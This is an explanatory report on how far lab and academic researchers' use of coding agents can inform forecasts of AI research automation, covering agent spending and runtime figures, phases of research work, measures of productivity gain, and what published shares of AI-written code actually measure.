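# Personal experience with coding agents as evidence in researchers' forecasts of AI research automation

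## What is being forecast, and how can using a coding agent bear on it?

Research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from choosing questions to judging results, with little or no human labour. Forecasters want to know when it will happen because AI that improves AI could speed up the whole field, perhaps very sharply. Researchers disagree about how near it is, and the disagreement partly tracks where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that most researchers at frontier labs (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general AI models) saw a fairly clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

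The two groups also spend their working days differently. Engineers at the labs work with coding agents for much of the day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at the company used more than $600 of agent computing a day. People who have watched an agent take over work that used to fill their week have evidence that occasional users lack. How much they can infer from it about research automation depends on which parts of research they have watched agents do and how many further assumptions the forecast needs.

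### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step software work by reading files, writing code, running commands and checking results. Earlier chatbots left most of those steps to the user. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change at the company. Between 2023 and 2025, staff asked chatbots for short snippets of code and copied the output into a text editor. From 2025, agents wrote and edited the code directly, sometimes whole files at a time.

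A test task that evaluators were developing in 2024 shows the difference. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the task, which is to replace an existing model's attention with sparse attention, finetune the model and measure its performance. Attention is the part of a model that relates each piece of a text to the others, and the computation it needs rises steeply as the text gets longer. Sparse attention reduces that computation by working out only some of the relations. Finetuning is a further, shorter round of training, which here lets the model adjust to the change.

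A researcher can describe this task to an agent in two sentences. The agent searches the code for the files that define attention and reads them, along with any files that depend on them. It writes the sparse version and runs a small test. If the test crashes, perhaps because two tables of numbers have different shapes, the agent reads the error message, edits the code and tries again. It may repeat this many times with nobody watching. When the test passes, the agent starts the finetuning run, checks the training log periodically for problems, and then runs the evaluation on the old and new models. The researcher gets back the changed code, two scores and a short summary of the work.

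If the new model scores worse, sparse attention may be a poor idea for this model, or the agent may have implemented it badly. One of Owen's interviewees raised this problem in 2024, asking whether anyone would give up on a method because an agent reported that it had failed. Another pointed to errors that are harder to notice than a crash, where the code runs but the results are mathematically wrong. So the agent can do a good deal of the checking, but somebody still has to judge whether the result shows what it appears to show. At OpenAI, in roughly the six months to July 2026, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

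### Three claims that are easy to run together

An engineer who has worked like this for a few months might make any of these claims:

- Agents write most of my code.
- AI research advances faster because of agents.
- AI research runs without people, or soon will.

The engineer can check the claim about code directly by looking at what the agent wrote and what ended up in the project. The claim about faster research has to be inferred, because it depends on how fast research would have gone with the same people and computers but without agents, which nobody can observe.

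Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how they affect work, shows how much one has to assume to make such an inference. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. To estimate the effect on research, Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and then applies standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output. This large estimate depends on the assumption about code quality, and others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion.

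OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, and it reports that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments. But it too expects overall progress to lag behind those increases, because research has many potential bottlenecks, any of which could limit progress however fast the rest of the process becomes.

The claim that research will run without people needs a longer inference still, because nobody has yet used systems that can do this. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that each new version of its model Claude might soon come from the version before it, "without human involvement". Present practice is some way from that. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy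 a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's position in November as being that "humans are still central to AI development".

Faster research also does not automatically lead to research without people. A lab could double its pace and still depend on a few dozen people for the decisions that agents make badly. An engineer who has felt the speedup has some evidence about pace, but much less about how hard it will be to hand those remaining decisions to agents.

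### Six phases of research, and the ones an agent's user sees

Identifying "those last decisions" requires a list of what AI researchers do, and until recently forecasters had no good list. They extended trends in whatever was easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the software tasks that AI could complete, and then guessed what level would amount to an automated researcher. The US database O\*NET, which economists use to break jobs into tasks, was little help. The first task in its closest entry to an AI researcher is analysing problems to develop solutions involving "computer hardware and software", which could cover almost anything a researcher does.

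Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a finer list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and rated each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). It describes the ratings as quite subjective. The table shows the six phases, with the sparse-attention project as the running example.

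| Phase | What it covers | In the sparse-attention project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing to spend two months and part of the cluster on cheaper processing of long texts |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Settling which relations the sparse version keeps, and what would make a fair comparison |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the sparse version and its tests |
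| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Launching the finetuning run and catching a machine that has stalled |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out whether a lower score comes from the idea or from a bug |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing the memo that recommends adopting or dropping the change |

OpenAI used these categories to sort the text that its researchers' agents processed. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote. A typical user at a lab therefore sees agents do a lot of work in the Build phase, a growing amount in Run, and very little in Decide.

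OpenAI counted tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Planning would take up a small share of them even if agents did it well, because a decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while the code for it may fill thousands of lines. The figures are therefore a good guide to what users have had the chance to watch agents do, but a weaker guide to what agents can do.

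Experience can also differ a lot within a phase. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). Both are ordinary engineering work. A researcher who mainly asks agents to watch training runs and a colleague who mainly asks them for inference code could form opposite impressions of the same model.

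The list describes research as people do it now, a limitation Epoch AI acknowledges. Future systems might make progress in completely different ways, and some tasks might disappear. For example, AI systems that share information in other ways may not need the memo in the last row.

### Speed gain, value gain and progress gain

Even within the phases that users see well, "agents make me three times faster" can mean several things. The *speed gain* is how many times longer the same tasks would take without AI. The *value gain* is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it. The *progress gain* is how many times faster AI research as a whole advances because of AI tools.

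METR (2026) uses a simple example to separate speed from value. In an eight-hour day, an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), each taking an hour. Then an agent halves the time for a pull request but makes no difference to documents. If the engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, the output is four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the speed gain is 12/8, or 1.5.

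The same engineer could just as honestly give a lower figure. The old day's output of four documents and four pull requests took eight hours and now takes six, so the speed gain is 8/6, or about 1.33. Under some simplifying assumptions, chiefly that people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task, the value gain lies between this figure and the higher one. METR illustrates this by measuring value as √(documents × pull requests), so that adding more of one without the other brings diminishing gains. The old day is then worth √(4 × 4) = 4, and the new day, with four documents and eight pull requests, is worth √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a value gain of about 1.4.

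As agents improve, the gains in value and speed diverge. Suppose that a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with an agent, while a document still takes an hour. On METR's formula the value gain is about 2.2, but the speed gain is 3 on the engineer's new tasks and only 1.7 on the old ones. The gap arises because people take on work that they would not have done by hand. METR (2026), in a survey of technical workers, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the speed gain is high, but the dashboard isn't that important to the project.

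Progress gain is even further from what the engineer can feel. In an extension of the first example, each day's work sets up a 16-hour experiment, and the next piece of work has to wait for the result, so one cycle takes 24 hours. With a value gain of 1.4, the engineer does the equivalent of the old day's work in about 5.7 hours, which shortens the cycle to about 21.7 hours and gives a progress gain of about 1.1. If the experiment took one hour, the progress gain would be about 1.35, even though the engineer's speed gain and value gain would be the same. These figures are only an illustration, since a real lab runs many experiments side by side.

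### What eight researchers expected in 2024

Before coding agents were in daily use, Owen asked eight AI researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs what AI would automate in their own work over the next five years. All eight expected engineering, such as writing and debugging code, to be automated first. They described forming hypotheses and planning as vital but fairly quick, and engineering as the time-consuming part. The full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), classed high-level planning and the analysis of results as harder to automate because they require deep reasoning in new situations.

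The eight participants disagreed widely about the pace of progress. Two expected that within five years agents would implement code and experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work, based on how they said they spend their time. One of them imagined that "the model would both manage the code base and run the experiments". Two others expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity improvement of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four fell in between, expecting useful assistants but few fully automated tasks.

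Eight people are too few to represent a profession, and most of them stressed their low confidence in their predictions. Still, the order they expected matches what OpenAI has since recorded, with coding far ahead of planning. The two optimists have been the most accurate about timing so far. In September 2026, about two years into the five-year period, OpenAI announced that it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

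The interviews also show why two researchers using the same tool could make different forecasts. When Owen asked what it would mean if AI could do the sparse-attention task unaided, one participant, who had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, said that 60% of their time "would be automated". Another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months. Owen could not say how much either saving would speed up whole projects, because that depends on the supply of computing power and on whether doing more of the same tasks brings diminishing returns.

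## How much more do lab researchers use coding agents than academics?

Lab researchers almost certainly use coding agents far more than academics do, but the published figures measure the two groups differently. OpenAI has published two reports on its own research organisation, the first of which Fortune (2026) called "an unusually granular picture", and a study of who uses its coding agent and how. The nearest equivalent for academics is a study of what scientists ask ChatGPT, which is mainly a chatbot.

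### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, but was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's figure for October as $2,400 a day. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, bases that estimate on trend lines fitted to the spending data. The October figure is consistent with it, at about four times the figure from roughly two months earlier.

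OpenAI calculates these sums by valuing the tokens that a researcher's agents use at API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay to call its models from their own software. Running the models presumably costs OpenAI less. Prices also affect the apparent growth, because a researcher who switches to a more expensive model will seem to use agents more even if the tasks stay the same. OpenAI says that the count covers most agent use but not all, because the tools change so quickly.

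List prices give a rough idea of what it would cost an outsider to work this way. Over 220 working days, $600 a day comes to $132,000 a year, and the October median of $2,400 a day comes to $528,000. The larger figure is about fourteen times the $37,000 annual stipend that the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship paid doctoral students in 2025. At list prices, a professor who wanted five students to work like OpenAI's median researcher would pay more than $2.6 million a year. Subscriptions and academic discounts could lower that a lot, though they usually come with limits on use.

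Token use also varies very widely among researchers. By mid-August, those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 of tokens a day, over eleven times the median and equivalent to about $1.5 million a year. Fortune interprets this to mean that a few people have become comfortable running many agents while most use them "more sparingly and hesitantly".

Differences between jobs may also explain some of the spread. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. It is hard to tell whether these support staff raise or lower the median, since infrastructure builders probably use agents heavily and managers perhaps less. Either way, half of the research organisation used no more than the median amount in August, so whether someone works at a frontier lab is only a crude guide to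 how much they have watched agents do.

### How long the agents run

OpenAI also compares how long agents run with how long people work. As of mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A workday is eight hours, so agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person worked, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. By October, average daily runtime was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, or nearly 46 hours, according to The Rundown AI.

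Totals like these are possible because agents run in parallel. Someone who keeps four agents busy from nine to five uses four agent-workdays. The count also includes subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its job, so a single request can add several agents' time to the total. In October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

An hour that an agent spends on a bad approach adds as much to total runtime as an hour spent finishing the job. In October, agents still completed fewer than half of the delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. The 3.1 figure therefore does not show that agents do the work of three extra researchers for every human one.

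Both the August and the October figures are averages, which a small number of very heavy users can pull up. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, gives a better idea of the ordinary user. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. These numbers cover every department, including legal and recruiting, and predate the summer's growth, so the median researcher's runtime today is probably much higher. But they show how an organisation can report very large totals while many of its members use agents for only part of the day.

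Some evidence suggests heavy use at a second lab, Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent, and counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It also measures something different from spending or runtime, so it cannot be used to tell which lab uses agents more.

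### The same agent outside the company

Johnston and colleagues compare OpenAI's workers with two groups of customers: organisational users, who have business or enterprise accounts, and individual users, who have personal accounts. Output tokens in the table are those the models write, across Codex and ChatGPT. The figures cover the period up to 11 June 2026.

| | OpenAI workers | Organisational users | Individual users |
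|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Almost all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |

Outside OpenAI, Codex has a small share of users but a much larger share of tokens, because the people who adopt it use it intensively. This is clearest among engineers. In organisational accounts with good data on job titles, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of those engineers' combined tokens. So a minority of outside engineers already rely heavily on agents, while many of their colleagues do not use Codex at all. At OpenAI, the average engineer produces 99% of their tokens with Codex, according to *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the study.

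The groups differ even more in how many agents they run at once. Nearly 29% of users at OpenAI had five or more running simultaneously at some point in the week. Most outside users never ran two at once, and most of those who did never ran more than two. However, Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported at the start of June that more than 60% of Codex users ran more than one task at the same time at some point in the day. The disagreement may be partly due to definitions, since Johnston and colleagues count only work in separate threads that overlaps for more than 30 seconds.

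Part of the gap is a time lag. Johnston and colleagues write that usage inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like usage in outside organisations in mid-2026. Adoption can also rise fast once it starts, so outside organisations might catch up with where OpenAI was quite quickly. In OpenAI functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April, and then to roughly 75% within a month, during a company-wide push that included training sessions. But use among OpenAI's researchers has kept growing too. Their median token output was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, the largest rise of any department.

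As The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* points out, every number in the study comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. The company has an obvious interest in publicising heavy use and presenting its own offices as the future of work, which is a good reason to be careful with the study's predictions. This matters less for the comparison between groups, because the study measures all three by the same token count. A larger problem here is that none of the three groups consists of academics. A university researcher with a personal subscription would be among the individual users, alongside people who use Codex for hobbies and household finances.

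### What academic scientists ask ChatGPT to do

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, an OpenAI programme that gives academics free access. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. When scientists asked ChatGPT to carry out research tasks, they followed up about a third of the time to ask for clarification, checking or revision.

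Earlier and broader figures give a similar impression. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported in January that most scientists and engineers who used ChatGPT did so for writing and communications, and that the smallest share used it for analysis and calculations. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that roughly 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending almost 8.4 million messages, or between six and seven each. These users include students and engineers as well as academics. A researcher at OpenAI can run agents for longer in one day than it would take to send a year's worth of such messages.

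Academics may see more of AI's research judgement than their lighter use suggests. OpenAI's web page presenting the results, *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often asked it to propose what to investigate. When they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for criticism or refinement. A scientist who regularly asks for research ideas has some direct experience of AI's judgement about what is worth doing. A lab engineer who mostly delegates code may have less, since planning makes up so little of what OpenAI's agents write.

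The comparison with OpenAI's researchers is loose for several reasons, and they do not all push in the same direction:

- The study covers ChatGPT, so a scientist who also runs a coding agent from another company would look like a lighter user than they are.
- The scientists come from seven fields, including biology, chemistry and earth sciences. Many of them would have less code to hand over than an AI researcher does, whatever tools they had.
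- They enrolled in a programme about using AI, which probably makes them keener than the average academic. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people observed differ systematically from those not observed.

Forecasters would most like to know about academic machine learning researchers, who do much the same work as lab staff, but neither study isolates their use of coding agents. Computer science is one of the seven fields in *Science at the Frontier*, but the field includes much besides machine learning, and the data still come from ChatGPT. Academic machine learning researchers probably use agents more than the average scientist in the study, because they write a lot of code and follow AI closely. How close they come to OpenAI's median researcher is unknown, but the cost alone makes it unlikely that many of them match it.

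Although the scientists in the study were light users, 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would take less time. Expecting faster discovery is a much weaker claim than forecasting research automation, and people who sign up for free AI tools are likely to be optimistic about them. Still, the result suggests that someone can expect AI to help a great deal without having spent months working with agents.

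### Why the labs use agents so much more

Money is the most obvious reason for the difference. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI sets no limits on how much AI its staff may use, so an employee can try ten approaches to a problem and discard nine. Academics usually have to ration their use. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* describes a plan to give up to 200,000 researchers worldwide free access to ChatGPT. The round that opened on 23 November 2026 offers 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. Each grant gives the recipient and up to two collaborators ChatGPT Plus, a standard personal subscription. This is a real help to a small research group, but falls far short of unlimited use.

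Lab staff can also get models before anyone else. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, guesses that a jump in OpenAI's median spending in late July came from internal access to an unreleased model. Mink, writing for The Rundown AI, argues that early access gives labs time to learn how to do research with a new model, and that large computing budgets then let them apply those lessons at scale. If so, academics who get the same model months later start with less practice and less money.

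Agents are also more useful when they can read the relevant files, run the tests and launch jobs on the right machines, and labs have strong reasons to set this up. OpenAI's staff say that agents are particularly good at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Labs also have very large shared codebases, and an agent that can navigate them spares researchers many questions to colleagues about code they have never seen. A doctoral student working with a few hundred lines of their own code needs this help less.

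The work itself also differs. Johnston and colleagues describe software as an area where AI's outputs are "comparatively easy to verify", and much of the daily work at an AI lab is software. There is no similarly quick way to check AI's output when the task is reading a paper or drafting a grant application, and many scientists spend much of their time on such tasks.

Johnston and colleagues argue that if only model quality mattered, people would use agents in similar ways wherever the same model was available. They take the large differences between groups as evidence that context also matters, including access to files, training and managers' expectations. This is plausible, and the rapid change in OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams supports it. The argument is weaker as an explanation of the whole gap, because OpenAI's staff chose to work at an AI company and many were presumably enthusiastic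 about such tools before they arrived. To the extent that they use unreleased models, they also aren't using the same models as people elsewhere.

Which of these causes dominates matters for forecasting. If lab researchers use agents more because they have bigger budgets and newer models, they are seeing early what academics will probably see later, and academics have reason to take their reports seriously. If the main cause is that lab work suits agents, more tokens would not give a field biologist the same experience, and lab researchers' impressions may not apply even to the less code-heavy parts of AI research. The evidence so far suggests a mixture of causes but doesn't show the proportions.

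Some academics are already heavy users. Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor outside machine learning, and his students use both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code for research, according to Axios. The Codex data suggest that there are others, since daily runtime among the top 1% of individual users rose by about half during the spring of 2026, although the study does not include their occupations. Heavy agent use usually goes together with a lab job and a lab's models and colleagues, so it is hard to tell which of these shapes a researcher's expectations. Heavy users at universities and light users at the labs are especially informative because they separate agent use from the other factors.

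## What does the share of code written by AI measure?

"Agents write most of my code" is the easiest of an engineer's claims to check, and companies publish their own version of it, the share of their new code that AI writes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now put this share at 75% or more, which doesn't necessarily mean that AI does most of the engineering. How much a forecaster can learn from such a figure depends on what the company counted as AI-written and what total it compared that with. Of the four companies with well-known figures, only Anthropic has explained its count in any detail.

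### The published figures

| Date | Company and speaker | Share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google, Sundar Pichai | Over 25% | New code that engineers then reviewed |
| April 2025 | Microsoft, Satya Nadella | "maybe 20%, 30%" | A spoken estimate for some projects, with no definition |
| Autumn 2025 | Google, Pichai | 50% | New code |
| April 2026 | Google, Pichai | 75% | New code that engineers approved |
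| Spring 2026 | OpenAI, Greg Brockman | About 80% | No definition |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, official report | Over 80% | Lines merged into production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude |

Google has the longest series of figures. *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024) reported the first, and *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026) gives the two later ones. In late October, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) still cited April's 75% as the latest figure. According to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026), Pichai described the code as AI-generated and approved by engineers. That description doesn't specify whether Google counts characters, lines or accepted suggestions, or how the count changes when an engineer rewrites the AI's code before approving it.

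Microsoft's figure is much less precise. Nadella was speaking on stage and limited the estimate to "some of our projects", and The Verge's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code* noted that it was unclear how Microsoft measured it. The Express Tribune's *AI now writes up to 30% of Microsoft’s code* (2025) dropped the qualification and applied the figure to the company's software projects in general. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* was still repeating the figure more than a year later. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported that over 90% of its developers used its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, and that AI reviewed 90% of its pull requests, but these figures measure use of AI tools rather than the share of code written by AI.

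Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the 80% figure at an investor conference and said it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* points out that this could mean either that AI writes 80% of the lines OpenAI commits or that AI plays some part in 80% of its coding work. Brockman had also said that models went from handling about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80% in December 2025. That is a claim about what models can do, and it is easy to confuse with the share of code they write.

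In autumn 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an earlier forecast of 90% AI-written code was "absolutely true" within the company, then added that it held "on many teams". In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compared this claim with other public statements and private conversations with employees. It concluded that AI wrote about half of the lines merged across Anthropic, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If one also counted scripts that were run once and discarded, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood Research urged Anthropic to publish an official figure and explain what it included.

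The figure Anthropic published in June 2026 nearly meets that request. The company says the share was in the low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025. It also says its leaders have given estimates of 90% or more because they include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its system for tracing lines to Claude has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. A rise from a few per cent to over 80% in fifteen months is far too large for a change of definition to explain. Anthropic's engineers clearly work differently now, though the share doesn't measure what they have gained from it.

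### One afternoon's code, counted four ways

Suppose that an agent drafts 200 lines for a project. The engineer accepts them, later rewrites 40 of them, adds another 40 by hand, and merges the resulting 240 lines as a single change. Along the way, the agent also writes 760 lines of scripts that the engineer runs once and deletes. The AI's share of that afternoon's code depends on the count:

| What is counted | Calculation | AI's share |
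|---|---|---|
| Merged lines that the agent wrote | 160 of 240 | 67% |
| Accepted suggestions, out of all lines written for the project | 200 of 280 | 71% |
| All code, including throwaway scripts | 920 of 1,000 | 92% |
| Merged changes with an AI co-author | 1 of 1 | 100% |

These differences are larger than the gap between Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80%, so the two figures don't show which company relies more on AI.

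The share also depends on which code is counted in the total. Nadella spoke of code "inside of our repos", which, taken literally, includes code from earlier years. If a company has ten million lines of old code and adds a million in a year, three quarters of them written by AI, then AI has written 75% of the new code but only about 7% of all its code. Nadella may just have been speaking loosely, but Microsoft's lower figure is still poor evidence that it was using AI less than Google at the time.

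Outsiders' counts vary even more. METR (2026) reported in February that Claude Code authored about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. In August Amplifying (2026), which publishes counts of agents' activity, sampled GitHub's 600 most recent public pull requests and found an agent's mark on 21% of them, with Claude Code alone accounting for 18%. Agent use had presumably grown between the two counts, but commits and pull requests are also different units, and 600 consecutive requests cover only a short period. Both methods miss AI-written code that carries no mark. EconoTimes reports that in a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025. Under that wording, a function that an engineer wrote and an AI tidied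 up could count in full.

### Why a high share can go with a modest gain

Even a well-defined share doesn't measure how much code is written. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand and now merges 7,000, of which AI writes 90%. People still write the other 700 lines, which is 70% as many as before. In general, if total code output grows by a factor of G and AI writes a fraction s of it, people write G × (1 − s) times as much as they used to.

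With Anthropic's own figures in this formula, if engineers there merge eight times as much code as before and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge. The engineers seem unlikely to be typing more code than before, and one employee quoted in Anthropic's report had not written any for about five months. Much of the remaining 20% is probably automatically generated code, or Claude's work that the tracing system missed.

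The share also doesn't measure how people spend their time. An engineer might spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week typing code, and the rest deciding what to build, reading, testing and talking to colleagues. If AI does 90% of the typing and nothing else changes, the same work takes 31 hours, so the engineer is about 1.3 times as fast. Three extra hours of reviewing and repairing the AI's code would reduce that to about 1.2. Real agents also run tests and track down bugs, so another engineer with the same 90% share could gain much more.

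Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers there would be less than twice as productive, mainly because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Kwa gives examples from METR of work that nobody would have done by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa points out that such code still has some value. If an agent makes a task 25 times faster and a sensible engineer chooses to spend an hour on it, that hour should be worth at least as much as an hour of writing important code by hand. The extra code is then worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as important code that would take equally long to write by hand. This minimum is very low, and some of the extra work is worth far more. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic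 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. Kwa's central estimate, which Kwa calls sketchy, is 1.8 times, and it would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. But Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Wordiness could explain that rise only if Claude had become much wordier within six months, and Kwa has seen little sign of this.

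More code also means more to review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code needed revision. Anthropic also reports that human review of code is becoming a bottleneck.

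AI may increase the amount of code written much more than the amount of finished software that reaches users. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases on GitHub. Releases are an imperfect measure of finished software, since each one might now contain more.

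### What happens near 100%

The share becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. A move from 90% to 99% cuts the lines that people write from ten in every hundred to one, although it looks like a small step. Small errors in tracing who wrote the code are enough to hide a change like that. If a company's system misses 5% of the AI's lines, it measures a true share of 99% as about 94%, the same figure it would get if engineers wrote 6% of the code and the system missed nothing.

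The main problem, which better tracing would not solve, is that the share can barely rise any further. An agent that needs an engineer's help every ten minutes and an agent that works alone for a week can both write 99% of the code. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, have long written nearly all of the world's machine code, and programmers still had plenty to do. An engineer whose agents already write almost everything will therefore learn little from the share, and more from how often they have to step in and how vague their instructions can be before the agent goes wrong.

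The volume of code can keep growing after the share written by AI has levelled off, but it is no easier to interpret. OpenAI gave no headline figure like Anthropic's eightfold increase for its researchers' faster coding. It says the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which would allow more experiments with or without agents. OpenAI thinks measures such as how often agents succeed at researchers' tasks could be more useful, although they are harder to develop and check.

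### Estimating hours instead of counting lines

Another approach is to estimate how long the finished work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI tried this with the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. It collected 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and had three AI models estimate how many hours each would have taken one experienced engineer who knew the code but had no AI tools. The models worked from the description, the number of lines changed in each file and a sample of the code. Epoch AI warned them against judging by length, since a 500-line mechanical renaming can be quick while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day.

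Epoch AI took the middle of the three estimates, divided the hours evenly among the days when people committed work to that change, and totaled each person's hours for each day. Its main results cover 41 core contributors.

| Quarter | Days with contributions, over all 41 people | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
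| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so the last column is a sign that AI helped a great deal. The rise from 2% to 8% over a year, which Epoch AI highlights, starts from only two days out of 101. The later quarters are more convincing, with three such days in the third quarter of 2025 and about 69 in the second quarter of 2026. Nearly all of the growth came in 2026. Even then, about 75% of the days contained less than 12 hours' worth of work, though on some of these days people were presumably busy mostly with something else.

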